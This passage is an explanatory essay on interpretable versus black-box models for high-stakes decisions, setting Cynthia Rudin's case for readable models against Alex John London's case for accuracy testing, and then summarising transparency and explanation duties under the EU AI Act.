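Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that developers should build readable models from the start when a decision can seriously harm someone. An explanation added afterwards, such as a heatmap, must be wrong about some cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. If the explanation always matched the original model, it could replace the model.

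Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. She reports that the difference in accuracy is often small for data with meaningful features, such as medical or criminal records. One example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, that predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used.

The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. He argues that careful tests of whether a system is accurate and reliable for a defined use protect patients better than requiring that someone be able to explain it.

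The asthma case supports Rudin against anyone who relies on ordinary test scores. It is weaker evidence against London's position, because a trial in which doctors followed the model's advice could have exposed the rule. But such a trial would have put patients at risk to find a rule that a doctor could read off a graph. When a readable model is about as accurate, developers lose little by choosing it and can find faults they never thought to test for. Language models have no readable alternative with comparable abilities, so their developers have to rely on tests and whatever partial explanations they can get.

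European law also treats data quality and explanation separately. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to examine them for biases. Article 13 requires them to make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions, which is much less than an account of the model's internal steps. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A bank that has balanced its training data in line with Article 10 may still owe a rejected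 loan applicant an explanation under Article 86.
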